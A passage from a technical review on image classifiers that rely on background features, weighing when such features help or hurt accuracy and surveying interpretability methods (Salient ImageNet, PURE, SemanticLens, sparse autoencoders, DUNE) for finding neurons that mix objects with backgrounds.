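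Averaging is linear, so with enough detectors a final layer could in principle still cancel the digit, as in the earlier toy example of two mixed neurons. The experiment shows only that retraining did not find such a combination, and one may have existed. The images also suit attention unusually well because the photograph and digit never overlap. A bird standing in reeds shares many positions with its background, so selecting positions would separate the two less cleanly.

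## Third view: background features often help

The third view is that classifiers fail on unusual backgrounds because they rely on the usual ones, but that this reliance prevents more errors than it causes. This is most convincing for photographs where the object is hard to see and for species that live in only one kind of habitat. It is less convincing as a defence of ordinary training, because in several experiments classifiers relied much less on backgrounds and lost little or no average accuracy.

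### A bird behind reeds

Suppose 90% of photographs show the bird clearly, and a classifier that uses only the bird identifies 99% of these correctly. In the other 10%, reeds hide most of the bird and the classifier is right 60% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 95.1%. Suppose also that the background matches the bird in 95% of photographs, whether or not reeds hide the bird.

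If waterbirds and landbirds are equally common, the ideal classifier multiplies the odds from the bird by the odds from the background. The background gives odds of 19 to 1, a clear bird 99 to 1, and a hidden bird only 1.5 to 1. When bird and background disagree, the classifier therefore follows the bird if it is clear and the background if the bird is hidden. The table shows this classifier's accuracy, in per cent, as fewer backgrounds match the bird.

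| Backgrounds that match | Bird only | Bird, or background if the bird is hidden | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95.1 | 98.6 | 95 |
| 60% | 95.1 | 95.1 | 60 |
| 50% | 95.1 | 94.1 | 50 |
| 0% | 95.1 | 89.1 | 0 |

The last row also gives the worst-group accuracy, since it covers only birds on the wrong background. The ideal classifier for the training data has an average accuracy of 98.6% and a worst-group accuracy of 89.1%. A gap like this results from using good evidence, and closing it would lower accuracy on familiar data by 3.5 points.

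Most of the gap on Waterbirds has a different cause. Kirichenko and colleagues' test with plain grey backgrounds showed that the birds were clear enough for the network to recognise, but that the usual backgrounds outweighed them in its predictions.

### Habitats, courts and fields

In *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025) criticize the habit of calling every frequent pairing of object and background a spurious correlation. To measure how much the background helps, they used a detector to crop each picture to the object. They also tried combining the two by taking the answer from the crop or the full picture, whichever had the higher confidence after adjusting for the detector's confidence in the object. The table gives accuracy in per cent. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong, and Spawrious consists of artificial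 pictures of dogs in which each breed has its own background in training and a different one in the test.

| Model and test | Full picture | Crop | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2, ImageNet | 82.1 | 77.2 | 82.4 |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet | 82.4 | 82.2 | 83.4 |
| SigLIP 2, ImageNet-A | 60.9 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet-A | 10.4 | 30.0 | 25.6 |
| ConvNeXt, species of fungi | 47.6 | 45.0 | 48.2 |
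| ConvNeXt, Spawrious | 37.9 | 94.3 | 83.0 |
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds (worst group) | 88.5 | 92.1 | 91.4 |

Cropping lowered accuracy on fungi even though the classifier used on cropped images had been trained on such images. BioCLIP, a version of CLIP for biology, lost more, falling from 18.6% to 13.6%. Janouskova and colleagues suggest that the background helps because many fungi grow only under certain conditions, which can be seen in the surroundings, and that neighbouring specimens help too. They also note that the detector worked less well on fungi, so some of the loss may come from bad crops. Bad crops may also explain some of SigLIP 2's loss on ImageNet.

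As with the camera-trap crops, some of the benefit may come from enlarging the object. On ObjectNet, a set of photos of household objects in unusual positions and places, the crop raised ConvNeXt's accuracy by 13.6 points, but cropping every picture to its centre raised it by 11.8. On ImageNet-A, the same crop raised accuracy by 19.6 points and the centre crop by only 3.4, so the background probably did matter there.

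A background narrows down the possible classes even without the object. When Bersch and colleagues removed the objects from ImageNet photographs, about a quarter of the models' wrong answers were among the 25 classes most similar to the correct one, roughly nine times as many as expected by chance.

Whether a classifier can legitimately use the background as evidence depends on what links it to the object and on what the classifier is for. A fungus that needs a certain kind of forest will still need it next year, so the forest remains useful evidence. By contrast, *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 92.2% on WeedCrop, an agricultural dataset, and 91.1% on patches of the same pictures that show mostly background. On OpenSprayer, another agricultural dataset, the accuracies were 93.4% and 70.2%. Links this strong may well come from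 where and how people took the photographs, in which case a farmer with a different field or camera could not rely on them.

Whether background features help can depend on the purpose. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) reports that ImageNet classifiers detected "basketball" in parts of the picture that showed players and the court, which helps with sorting sports photographs but not with finding the ball.

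### When removal makes a model worse

In these cases the background provides information that the object does not. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) showed that removing a background feature can increase errors even when the feature adds no information. This can happen in overparameterised models, which have more adjustable weights than training examples, so that many different settings of the weights fit the data perfectly.

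In their smallest example, a linear model has to predict a number y from two core features, z₁ and z₂, and a spurious feature s:

y = 2z₁ + 2z₂

s = z₁ + αz₂

Together, z₁ and z₂ determine y exactly, so s is redundant. But the only training example has z₁ = 1, z₂ = 0, s = 1 and y = 2, so it contains no information about how z₂ affects y. The model uses the weights with the smallest sum of squares among those that fit the example. Standard training finds the same weights in linear models of this kind.

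- **Without s**, the model needs a weight of 2 on z₁ and leaves z₂ at 0. It predicts 2z₁.
- **With s**, it can split the weight, putting 1 on z₁ and 1 on s. The sum of squares is then 2 instead of 4. It predicts z₁ + s, which equals 2z₁ + αz₂.

The true weight on z₂ is 2. The model's weight is off by 2 without s and by |α − 2| with s, so keeping s reduces the error if α is between 0 and 4. At α = 2, the weight is exactly right, even though z₂ never varied in training, because s happened to carry the correct weight for it. At α = 5, the weight is off by 3, and removing s would reduce the error.

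With a third core feature, the same removal can help one group and hurt another. Let y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃ and s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃, with the same single example and z₃ = 0. The model with s predicts 2z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃, and the model without it still predicts 2z₁. For test cases that differ mainly in z₂, only the model with s is right. For cases that differ mainly in z₃, the model with s is wrong by 4 per unit of z₃, and the model without it is wrong by 2.

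The general condition has the same form. The training data determine the weight w that the model puts on s, and w* is the weight that would work best for whatever varies in the test data but did not vary in training. Keeping s reduces the error if w has the same sign as w* and is less than twice the size of w*. Since w* depends on the core features in the test data, the link between background and label is not enough to tell whether removing s will help. Khani and Liang proved that this remains true when background and label are independent, as they are in balanced data.

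The result assumes that s depends on the core features in the same way in training and testing. For photographs, this would mean that backgrounds are related to the birds in the test images as they were in the training images. If the background can take any value in its range regardless of the bird, the model with s provably always has the higher worst-case error.

### One point on average, twenty-six in the smallest group

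Khani and Liang then trained small neural networks on two image datasets. In Double-MNIST, each picture shows two handwritten digits, and the label is the left one. The right digit is the spurious feature, and it matches the left one 90% of the time. In CelebA, the task was to detect lipstick, with earrings as the spurious feature. Each network had 1,000 labelled training pictures. One version received the spurious feature (such as "wearing earrings") as a separate input alongside the picture, and the other received only the picture. The table gives the accuracy of both versions in per cent.

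| Test pictures | Share of test set | With the extra input | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-MNIST, all | 100 | 92.7 | 92.1 |
| Same digit twice | 90 | 96.6 | 94.8 |
| Different digits | 10 | 53.4 | 64.1 |
| CelebA, all | 100 | 83.5 | 82.5 |
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0 | 85.4 | 82.0 |
| Earrings only | 3.4 | 33.3 | 59.1 |
| Lipstick only | 28.8 | 79.6 | 85.2 |
| Both | 15.8 | 95.0 | 84.1 |

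In a third test, on detecting toxic comments with and without words such as "gay" or "Chinese", average performance fell by a similar amount, from 90.1% to 89.0%.

Removal reduced average accuracy every time, but by about one point, while accuracy for people with earrings and no lipstick rose by 26 points. The average loss also depends on how common each group is. If the four CelebA groups were equally large, the network without the extra input would have the higher average accuracy, 77.6% compared with 73.3%.

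These experiments removed only the separate input, which is less than the paper's title suggests. The pictures still showed the right digit and the earrings. Without the separate input, the network was still about 31 points less accurate when the two digits differed, so it evidently still used the right digit. The results show the effect of withholding one reliable signal from a network, which is milder than deleting a background feature from its layers.

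The loss also seems to come largely from scarce data. On Double-MNIST, it shrank as the number of labelled pictures grew. Khani and Liang also avoided most of it by using the network with the extra input to label 50,000 more pictures, then training a network without that input on those pictures. This brought average accuracy back to 92.7% on Double-MNIST and 83.2% on CelebA.

Another drawback of removal is that the model may rely more on the remaining spurious features. In a version of the linear example with two spurious features, each gets a weight of 2/3, and removing one raises the other's weight to 1. On CelebA, withholding hair colour reduced accuracy from 37.0% to 33.3% for people with earrings only. It is therefore worth checking whether a bird classifier has started to rely on reeds after water is removed.

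### Matchsticks and fireboats

A background that misleads for one ImageNet class may be essential for another. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) describes a neuron that seems to respond to mountains. It is spurious for the classes alpine ibex, marmot and ski, but core for valley and volcano. Removing the network's ability to detect mountains would make it better at recognising ibexes but unable to recognise volcanoes.

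The researchers had people label the most important neurons for each class in an adversarially trained ResNet-50 as core or spurious. For 324 classes with both kinds, they compared the pictures that the network wrongly assigned to the class with those it assigned correctly. In 84 classes, the spurious neurons were more active and the core neurons less active on the wrongly assigned pictures, so the spurious features had apparently caused the errors. For example, a cloudy sky made the network label a fireboat as an airship. In 17 classes the pattern was reversed, and the spurious features apparently made up for misleading core ones. For example, the network recognised a matchstick by its flame when most of the stick was outside the picture. The other 223 classes showed neither pattern.

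Where the pattern was clear, spurious features hurt in 83% of classes. The comparison probably makes these features look worse than they are, because a picture without a matchstick can only be labelled "matchstick" if something else in it raised the score. It also doesn't count how many pictures the network would have got wrong without the background. Singla and colleagues warn that removing spurious features completely may have unintended consequences.

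Their training experiment nevertheless suggests that networks use backgrounds more than they need to. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 with a penalty on sensitivity to non-core regions, and put random noise over those regions in about half of the batches. Accuracy with noise over the non-core regions rose from 52.0% to 63.9%, while accuracy on unaltered pictures went from 74.4% to 75.0%. The network saw intact backgrounds in the other batches, so it could still learn to use them where they helped.

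### Many background features instead of one

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*, argue for using more spurious features, as long as they fail independently. Suppose that in training all dogs are black and indoors, all cows are spotted and on grass, and all camels are brown and on sand. One model learns the animal's shape and the background, and another learns shape and fur. Both now see a brown dog on grass. Their scores for dog, cow and camel are:

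- shape and background: 0.4, 0.6, 0, so the answer is "cow"
- shape and fur: 0.4, 0, 0.6, so the answer is "camel"
- average of the two: 0.4, 0.3, 0.3, so the answer is "dog"

Both models are wrong and their average is right, because they agree on the shape and disagree on everything else.

The paper's theory extends this to models with two core features and three spurious ones. Each core feature adds one point to the right class. After the shift, each spurious feature keeps its link to the right class with probability 1 − p and otherwise adds its point to one of the three classes at random. At p = 0.9, it supports any particular wrong class with probability 0.3. A single model is certain to be wrong if all three spurious features support the same wrong class, which happens 2 × 0.3³ = 5.4% of the time. In another 16.2% of cases, the right class ties with a wrong one, and the model gets half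 of these wrong, so its total error rate is 13.5%. The paper's formula, p³/9, gives 8.1%, apparently because it omits some of these cases. Averaging two models with no features in common reduces the error rate to 2.7%, because at least four of the six spurious features must support the same wrong class to cause an error.

Lin and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits surrounded by 32 patches, each of whose colours predicted the digit perfectly in training. At p = 0.7, two networks with different starting weights were 71.1% and 71.8% accurate, and averaging the two networks raised accuracy to 78.6%. At p = 0.9, they scored 26.0% and 26.6%, and averaging them gave 29.3%. With a single colour feature, averaging helped little because both networks had learned the same one. Waterbirds resembles this case because only the background changes, between land and water.

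The idea may also explain the success of WiSE-FT, a method that averages the weights of CLIP before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet. Over five shifted versions of ImageNet, CLIP scored 58.1% before fine-tuning, 53.8% after it, and 63.0% with averaged weights. The averaged model correctly classified many pictures that both of the others got wrong, as in the brown dog example. Lin and colleagues also found that the fine-tuned model was far too confident on shifted pictures, so it dominated the average. Training it to be less confident raised the averaged model's score to 64.9%. But two versions of CLIP can also differ in their core features, and the only evidence that they use different features is a set of heatmaps.

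The theory also does not show that spurious features are better than none. In its equations, core features never fail, so a model that used only those would make no errors. The theory supports diversity for networks that will learn some spurious features anyway, and the evidence of feature contamination suggests that most networks do. In Prieto and colleagues' text network, overlapping directions for related words improved reconstruction, which suggests that mixing can help in a similar way as long as features keep appearing in their usual combinations.

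### If nobody knows what the backgrounds will be

Those who put worst-group accuracy first reply that all these benefits depend on a forecast. In the example with the reeds, using the background helps only if it matches more than 60% of the time where people use the classifier, and often nobody knows whether it will. In *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025), for example, the goal is to do well on data where the correlation is weaker than in training, or reversed, and some groups may be missing from the training data.

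An advantage of worst-group accuracy is that accuracy on any mixture of the groups can't fall below it, because accuracy on a mixture is a weighted average of the group accuracies. A classifier with a worst-group accuracy of 90% will be at least 90% accurate however often birds appear on the wrong background. This guarantee holds only if the distribution of pictures within each group stays the same. If the land backgrounds were forests and the water backgrounds were lakes, for example, the guarantee doesn't cover a gull in a desert.

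Recent evidence is mixed on how much accuracy this guarantee sacrifices. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), fine-tuning two models that process both images and text on more cases of spurious correlation made them more accurate on unfamiliar kinds, but less accurate on ordinary examples. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that GroupDRO reduced accuracy or confidence on the majority groups, while another correction improved the results without this loss. Most of the study's minority groups had only two examples, and a model could get both right by luck, so worst-case performance was hard to measure. An older test on medical data, *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), found that robust methods clearly beat ordinary training only when the spurious correlation was extreme, so ignoring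 the background may help little when the correlation is moderate.

A classifier can sometimes avoid the choice by learning what the background means in each new place. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) describes a way to do this without any new labels. The test case is a set of coloured digits in which shape gives the right label 75% of the time, and colour is a better guide in training but misleading in the test. The method works in three steps:

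1. A classifier that uses only shape labels the new pictures, and is right about 75% of them.
2. The method compares these guesses with the colours. Suppose they agree 30% of the time. If colour matches the true label in a share q of the pictures, then 0.75q + 0.25(1 − q) = 0.3, so q = 0.1.
3. Colour is therefore right 90% of the time if read in reverse, and the classifier combines it with shape on that basis.

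A network with ordinary training scored 27.9% on the test pictures, and the shape classifier scored 70.6%. After adaptation, accuracy was 88.1%, close to the 89.9% of a network trained on labelled pictures from the test distribution. On PACS, which has pictures in four styles, adaptation added two to three percentage points.

The calculation in the second step is valid only if the shape classifier's mistakes are unrelated to colour among pictures with the same label. With birds, this could fail if reeds both hide the bird and form part of the background. The method also needs a reliable classifier based on core features to start from, and many pictures from the new place. It therefore suits a camera trap, which collects enough pictures within weeks, but not a single holiday photo of a bird.

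## Can we tell which neurons mix concepts?

Researchers can find neurons that respond to backgrounds, and neurons that respond to two obviously unrelated things, such as dogs and mazes. They have much more trouble finding a neuron that mixes a bird with the water behind it. Most methods take the images that activate a neuron most strongly and look for different kinds of content among them, but waterbirds and water usually appear in the same images.

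### Asking people to label neurons

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, looked for neurons that respond to something other than the object, whether or not they are mixed. They used a ResNet-50 with adversarial training, which tends to make neurons easier for people to interpret. They ranked the neurons in its last hidden layer separately for each class and kept the top five:

importance = (neuron's weight in the class score) × (its average activity on images the network assigns to the class)

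Five paid workers then judged each pair of class and neuron. They saw the five images that activated the neuron most, out of those the network assigned to the class. They also saw heatmaps of the regions responsible and altered images that exaggerated whatever the neuron responded to. The neuron counted as core for that class if most workers thought it responded to part of the main object, and as spurious if most thought it responded to a separate object or the background. Of 1,160 pairs from 232 ImageNet classes, 160 were spurious, spread across 93 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt", all five neurons were spurious.

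To check that five images were enough, Singla and Feizi collected the 65 images of each class that most strongly activated a spurious neuron. They asked workers whether the heatmaps for the five strongest and the five weakest highlighted the same thing, and the majority said yes for 152 of the 160 neurons. They also added noise to the highlighted regions and tested an ordinary ResNet-50, a different network from the one whose neurons had been labeled. For the class "drake" (a male duck), noise over any spurious region, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while noise over any core region, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points.

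Singla and colleagues later extended the labels to all 1,000 ImageNet classes and found that 630 of the 5,000 class-neuron pairs were spurious, across 357 classes. When workers checked a larger set of images for each pair, they confirmed the labels for 96.5% of the core neurons but only 86.8% of the spurious ones.

These labels identify background neurons fairly well, but they cannot identify mixed ones. Workers gave one answer per neuron, so a neuron that responds to both a duck and its pond received whichever label most workers chose. They also saw images from only a single class, so a neuron that responds to both cats and cars would have seemed to respond only to cats if they judged it on cat images.

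### Background features in a minority of images

Ranking neurons by their average contribution can also miss a background feature that appears in only some of a class's images. Suppose a bird feeder adds 4 points to the "hummingbird" score but appears in 15% of hummingbird photographs, while the beak adds 1 point in all of them. The feeder's average contribution is 0.6, so it ranks below the beak, even though it adds four times as much to the score when it is present.

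Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, looked at variation instead of averages. For each image x, they multiplied every neuron's activity by its weight in the class score, which gives a vector of contributions ψ(x). They then used principal component analysis on the training images of each class. This finds perpendicular directions v₁, v₂ and so on, ordered by how much the contributions vary along them. The class score splits exactly into a constant and one term per direction:

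score = constant + α₁ + α₂ + …

αₗ = (sum of the entries of vₗ) × ((ψ(x) − average ψ) · vₗ)

This method can find a background feature even if every neuron is mixed, which a ranking of single neurons cannot do. In the earlier toy example, two neurons carried B + 1.5W and B − 1.5W, where B stands for the bird and W for the background. Among waterbirds, B is always +1, so all the variation comes from W. If the final layer uses only the first neuron, the first component is 1.5 × (W − average W), which is what the background adds to the score. If it gives both neurons equal weight, the entries of v₁ cancel and α₁ is zero, as it should be, because the background then has no effect on the score. In real photographs, the bird also varies, and a component may combine changes in the bird with changes in the background.

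For each class, Neuhaus and colleagues took the 128 components with the most variation. For each component, they generated an image that increased its value, starting from plain grey. They kept the ten components whose images the network most confidently assigned to the class. A researcher then looked at these images, the training images with the highest values for each component, and heatmaps. This review took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. A second person checked the results, which left 322 spurious features in 230 classes.

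This is fewer than the 630 in the extended Salient ImageNet, but Neuhaus and colleagues looked only for harmful features, which can trigger the class without the object. They also used a different network. When they applied their method to the network from the earlier work, the five most important hummingbird neurons all responded to similar images and did not detect the feeder, but the components did.

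They also noticed that some neurons counted as core for one class and spurious for another, and that the images for the two classes looked quite different. These neurons may be polysemantic, since the model has 2,048 neurons for 1,000 classes. But having both labels isn't enough to show that a neuron mixes concepts. The mountain neuron described earlier also had both, yet it seemed to respond only to mountains.

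To test other classifiers, Neuhaus and colleagues built Spurious ImageNet, which has 75 photographs for each of 100 pairs of a spurious feature and a class. Each photograph shows the feature without the object, such as graffiti without a freight car. They measure the probability that a classifier gives a higher class score to a random real example of the class than to a random photograph with only the spurious feature. A perfect classifier scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. The table shows averages over the 100 pairs.

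| Classifier | Training data | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with adversarial training | ImageNet | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 0.803 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B) | ImageNet | 0.850 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet | 0.882 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B) | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 0.917 |

The adversarially trained network looks worse than it should because it was one of four classifiers used to select the photographs. A photograph qualified only if at least two of the four wrongly predicted the class. The vision transformer and VOLO were not used in the selection and still made many such mistakes, so the features are not specific to one network. Neuhaus and colleagues also used the components to correct classifiers with a method called SpuFix.

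### Sorting a neuron's strongest images

Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, looked for mixing directly. They assumed that a neuron that responds to both dogs and mazes gets its input from different neurons in the layer below in each case. For each of the 100 images that excited a neuron most, they estimated the contribution of every lower neuron:

contribution = (lower neuron's activity) × (change in the upper neuron's activity per unit of change in the lower one)

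They then sorted the 100 lists of contributions into two groups with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. Each group defines a "virtual" neuron without changing the network, and a new image goes to the group whose contributions are closer to its own. In a ResNet-50, this separated one neuron's images into hairy dogs and mazes, another's into printed letters and orcas, and a third's into badgers and hot dogs with ketchup and mustard.

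K-means always returns the number of groups specified, even if the neuron has only one concept. Dreyer and colleagues therefore cropped each image to the part that activated the neuron, encoded the crops with CLIP, and checked whether distances between groups were much larger than distances within them. They were for a few hundred of the 2,048 neurons in the last hidden layer. But Dreyer and colleagues also described three of five randomly chosen neurons as polysemantic. Five neurons are too few to prove much, but they suggest that there is no sharp boundary between mixed and single-concept neurons, and that the number counted as mixed depends on the threshold.

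CLIP can also be wrong about which images belong together. Neuron 271 responded to toy windmills and to dogs' ears, and CLIP put the two kinds of image in separate groups. Dreyer and colleagues think the neuron was detecting triangles, which would make it monosemantic. The cat-and-car neuron presents the same difficulty, since sleekness was a possible shared property.

### Putting a number on mixing

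In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), Dreyer, Berend and colleagues turned the idea into a score. They encoded a neuron's strongest image crops with a model such as CLIP, split them into two groups, and compared the groups' average directions:

polysemanticity = 1 − (cosine similarity of the two averages)

The score is 0 if the two groups point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. In online studies with more than 200 people, this and related scores had correlations above 0.74 with the participants' judgements, which is good evidence that the scores match what people see in a neuron's example images. But the participants judged the same kind of images that the scores are calculated from, so the studies cannot reveal anything that those images leave out.

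By these scores, narrow networks such as ResNet-18 had more polysemantic neurons than wider ones, as superposition would predict. Neurons in vision transformers were less interpretable than those in ResNets. Penalizing neuron activity during training made neurons less polysemantic.

SemanticLens can also search for neurons that match a phrase. For the class "ox", it found neurons for palm trees and carts. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues used this kind of search on a network trained to detect melanoma. They identified 40 of the 512 neurons in the last hidden layer as responding to irrelevant things such as rulers, plasters and reddish skin, and removed them. A red tint still lowered the network's accuracy on images without melanoma by more than 20%. Much of the information about redness must therefore have passed through neurons that the search had missed.

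The Polysemanticity Index, which Gupta and Kumar (2025) proposed in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, combines three measurements of a neuron's 50 strongest image patches:

index = Ŝ × Q̂ × D̂

S measures how well the patches separate into clusters, Q measures how well the clusters match the class labels, and D measures how much better each cluster matches its best text description than its second best. A hat marks a measurement that has been compared with scrambled data and rescaled to between 0 and 1, where 0.5 is chance. The index for a neuron with no structure is therefore about 0.5³ = 0.125.

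This index is hard to trust for several reasons. To scramble the data for S, Gupta and Kumar rotate all the patches' CLIP vectors together. This leaves every distance unchanged, so it cannot break up the clusters, and real neurons should score no better than scrambled ones. Yet Gupta and Kumar report that S separates the two perfectly, so something else must explain that result. D does not compare the clusters with each other, so two clusters that both clearly show dogs can score well. The results are also unstable. The ranking of neurons from 40 patches correlated only 0.42 with the original ranking from 50, and with a different text encoder the correlation for D was 0.21.

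Gupta and Kumar also tested ten high-scoring neurons by replacing the patch that excited each neuron most. The neuron's activity rose when the replacement came from the same cluster and fell when it came from the neuron's other cluster. They present this as causal evidence for the clusters. But a neuron that responds to two concepts should respond strongly to both, and patches from both clusters were among the 50 that excited it most. The drop suggests that the rest of the image also matters, or that the neuron responds mainly to one concept.

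### Replacing neurons with sparse units

Sparse autoencoders do not try to interpret the original neurons. They rewrite a layer's activity h as a longer list u, and then try to recover h from it:

u = f(Eh + b)

ĥ = Du + d

Training adjusts the matrices E and D and the constants b and d so that ĥ is close to h while only a few units in u are active. The original network stays frozen, and the method needs no labels. A common version minimises

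‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (sum of the sizes of the entries of u),

where a larger λ means fewer active units. Another keeps a fixed number of the largest entries of u and sets the rest to zero. Each column of D is then a direction in the original layer, which researchers interpret by looking at the images that activate the corresponding unit.

A vision transformer produces a separate activity vector for each patch of an image, so the autoencoder usually trains on patches. In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of autoencoder on DINOv2, each with eight times as many units as the layer has neurons, using two random patches from each ImageNet training image. The reconstructions were imperfect, and classifiers were usually less accurate when they received ĥ in place of h. An autoencoder can also find different things from one training run to the next.

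### Splitting a neuron without error

DUNE, short for "disentangling units with no error", splits each original neuron into several subunits that add up to exactly the same activity. It works as follows:

1. It finds the image patches that excite the neuron most.
2. For each patch, it multiplies the activity of every neuron in the previous layer by the weight that connects it to this neuron. The products form a contribution vector, which DUNE scales to length 1 so that only the proportions matter.
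3. It clusters these vectors with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that chooses the number of clusters itself and leaves ambiguous points out. Each cluster should correspond to one concept. A weighted average of its vectors, again scaled to length 1, gives the concept's profile r.
4. It divides each incoming weight among the concepts. A group of concepts wins the weight from lower neuron j if

ρ × (smallest |rⱼ| inside the group) > (largest |rⱼ| outside it).

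The smallest group that meets this condition shares the weight equally. If no group does, all the concepts share it equally. DUNE sets the margin ρ, which lies between 0.05 and 1, to the value at which each subunit responds most to its own cluster and least to the others.

Suppose a neuron takes input from three lower neurons, for whiskers, wheels and curved edges, with weights 2, 3 and 1 and a constant of −1. For a typical cat, the lower activities are 2, 0 and 3. Multiplying each by its weight gives contributions of 4, 0 and 3, and dividing these by their vector length, 5, gives the profile (0.8, 0, 0.6). For a typical car, the activities are 0, 1.6 and 2, so the contributions are 0, 4.8 and 2, their length is 5.2, and the profile is (0, 0.92, 0.38).

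With ρ = 0.5, the cat unit gets all the weight for whiskers because 0.5 × 0.8 is more than 0, and the car unit gets all the weight for wheels for the same reason. For curved edges, 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 is less than 0.38, so the two units split the weight equally. The weights for whiskers, wheels and curved edges are then 2, 0 and 0.5 in the cat unit, and 0, 3 and 0.5 in the car unit. DUNE divides the constant by each unit's average share of the weights, which is one half for both, so each gets −0.5. The table shows the results, including those for an image with both concepts.

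| Image | Whiskers, wheels, edges | Cat unit | Car unit | Original neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2, 0, 3 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Car | 0, 1.6, 2 | 0.5 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| Cat on a car | 2, 1.6, 4 | 5.5 | 6.3 | 11.8 |

At ρ = 0.8, the cat unit would get the whole weight for curved edges, since 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 is more than 0.38. The sum would still be exact if the network adds the units before applying a ReLU or other non-linear function.

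The sum is exact for any division of the weights, even a random one. Exactness means the network behaves the same on every image, but it is no evidence that the subunits stand for separate concepts. Bağcı and colleagues tested separately whether they do. In the table, coherence measures how similar the images that activate a unit most strongly are in the network's own representation, from 0 to 100. Prediction is the correlation between a unit's activity and the activity expected from its best single concept. Reconstruction is the share of the variation in the layer's activity that the method preserves, and accuracy is the classifier's accuracy when it uses the reconstructed activity, both in per cent.

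| Method on DINOv2 | Coherence | Prediction | Reconstruction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 36.2 | 0.10 | 100 | 84.3 |
| Basic sparse autoencoder | 19.3 | 0.11 | 47.8 | 77.6 |
| JumpReLU autoencoder | 22.6 | 0.08 | 99.97 | 84.3 |
| Archetypal autoencoder | 51.6 | 0.33 | 84.8 | 81.3 |
| Matching-pursuit autoencoder | 56.9 | 0.32 | 90.3 | 82.9 |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 0.34 | 100 | 84.3 |

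The JumpReLU autoencoder reconstructed the layer almost perfectly, but its units were less coherent than the original neurons. DUNE had the best scores, but a correlation of 0.34 means a single concept still explains only a small part of what a typical subunit does. In another test, three models that process images and text judged which of two units had the more coherent images. They chose DUNE's units in 67% of comparisons, but those of semi-NMF, a simpler matrix factorisation method, in 78%. Semi-NMF's coherence score was only 51.2, so the two measures rank the methods differently.

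An experiment with an image-captioning model gives some evidence that does not depend on how coherent a unit's images look. Bağcı and colleagues suppressed the subunits that most supported a particular object, such as a cake. At several rates of removing that object from the captions, DUNE preserved more of the other objects than the original neurons or the autoencoders did.

In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) had already proposed a way to find polysemantic channels, the convolutional version of neurons, and split them into channels that each respond to one concept. The split also preserves the network's behaviour exactly. According to Bağcı and colleagues, who include Hesse and Fischer, the earlier method needs labels, leaves an uninterpretable remainder, and has been demonstrated only on convolutional networks.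 DUNE needs no labels and also works on vision transformers, though so far only in linear layers and the simplest kind of convolution.

DUNE relies on each lower neuron responding mostly to one concept. It can assign a lower neuron's weight to one concept or split it among several, but it cannot separate two concepts already mixed in that neuron's activity. It also processes each neuron separately, so many subunits in a layer may represent the same concept.

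### What the strongest images leave out

Clustering a neuron's strongest images works for dogs and mazes because they rarely appear together, but it can fail completely for a bird and its background. In the earlier toy example, the neuron ReLU(B + 1.5W) responds most to waterbirds on water, so its 100 strongest images all show that combination. The lower-layer neurons for bird and water contribute in the same proportions in all of these images, so PURE would find nothing meaningful to separate, and DUNE would find one cluster and leave the neuron whole. A coherence score would also rate the neuron as clean.

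Adding more birds on the wrong background would not help, because waterbirds on water would still produce the strongest responses. The only sign of mixing is the weaker response to landbirds on water. Detecting it requires images that vary bird and background separately, and a method that uses the full range of activity. The prediction score in the DUNE experiments uses the full range, but it depends on another model, SigLIP 2, to estimate which concepts are in each image.

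The choice of images also limits every method. A neuron may respond to something that the images do not contain, and sorting them will not reveal it. Bağcı and colleagues note that the image collection determines which concepts DUNE can find. Someone who probes an ImageNet network with ImageNet photographs will mostly see the combinations the network was trained on.

CLIP is also an imperfect test of whether a neuron mixes objects with backgrounds, because CLIP's output depends on backgrounds too. It may place ducks on water far from ducks on grass, which would make a neuron that responds only to ducks look polysemantic. Cropping each image to the part that activates the neuron reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since a rectangular crop around a duck usually includes some of the background.

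Concept detectors don't rely on the images that activate a neuron most strongly. A researcher picks a concept, such as "bird", marks it in some example images, and trains a linear classifier to recognise from a layer's activity which parts of an image show it. The classifier's weights give a direction for the concept. Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025) found in *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* that these detectors also pick up backgrounds. They trained detectors on ordinary photographs for seven networks, then pasted the objects onto other scenes. They divided the area where the detected and true regions overlap by the total area the two regions cover. The table shows the percentage change in this ratio on each kind of scene, compared with a mixture of all scenes.

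| Concept | Water | Forest | Garden | Indoors | Machinery | Road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | +5.4 | +10.8 | +1.8 | −9.0 | −18.7 | −2.0 |
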